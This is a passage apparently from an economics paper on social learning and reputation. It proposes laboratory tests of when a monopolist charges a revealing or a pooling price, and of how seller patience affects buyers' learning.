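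Lukyanov and colleagues cite related laboratory studies of pricing and reputation. Renner and Tyran (2004) studied prices that are slow to change in markets with regular customers, and Fehr and colleagues (2009) found that reputational incentives can improve the enforcement of contracts. The 2026 experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* examined how groups learn from each other's actions. None of these three studies tests how a monopolist chooses between a revealing price and a pooling price.

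An experimenter could test the model directly by ending each market with a known probability after every buyer, which would set the seller's discount factor. Suppose the public belief starts at 0.845 and signals have a precision of 0.7. If the market continues with probability 0.5, the seller should charge 0.7 and sell to everyone. If it continues with probability 0.95, she should charge 0.927 and sell only to buyers with high signals. Computerised buyers could follow the model exactly, so any departure from it would come from the seller.

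The weak incentives would be harder to deal with. The seller would lose only about 6% of her expected profit by charging the revealing price once in the first market, and about 8% by pooling forever in the second. Participants in the cascade experiments often made mistakes that cost them more than this, so an experimenter might need many markets to detect the effect of patience.

Other predictions about prices also need a test in which later buyers see both past prices and past decisions. These include the predictions that prices fall on average during learning, that a patient seller in the running example refuses to cut her price after bad news, and that experimentation collapses when she can offer secret discounts. The restaurant and cascade experiments establish that people learn from others' choices, but each of these predictions also depends on how well people interpret the prices at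 which those choices were made.

Pei's prediction that patience can slow learning is harder to test because his market also has an equilibrium in which buyers trust the seller from the start, so the theory would be consistent with an experiment in which buyers still trusted sellers quickly after the sellers were made more patient. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee is easier to test because it applies to every equilibrium. If an experimenter programmed 5% of sellers always to supply high quality and showed buyers each seller's full record, a seller who never supplied a bad product should meet at most four distrustful buyers, however patient she was.
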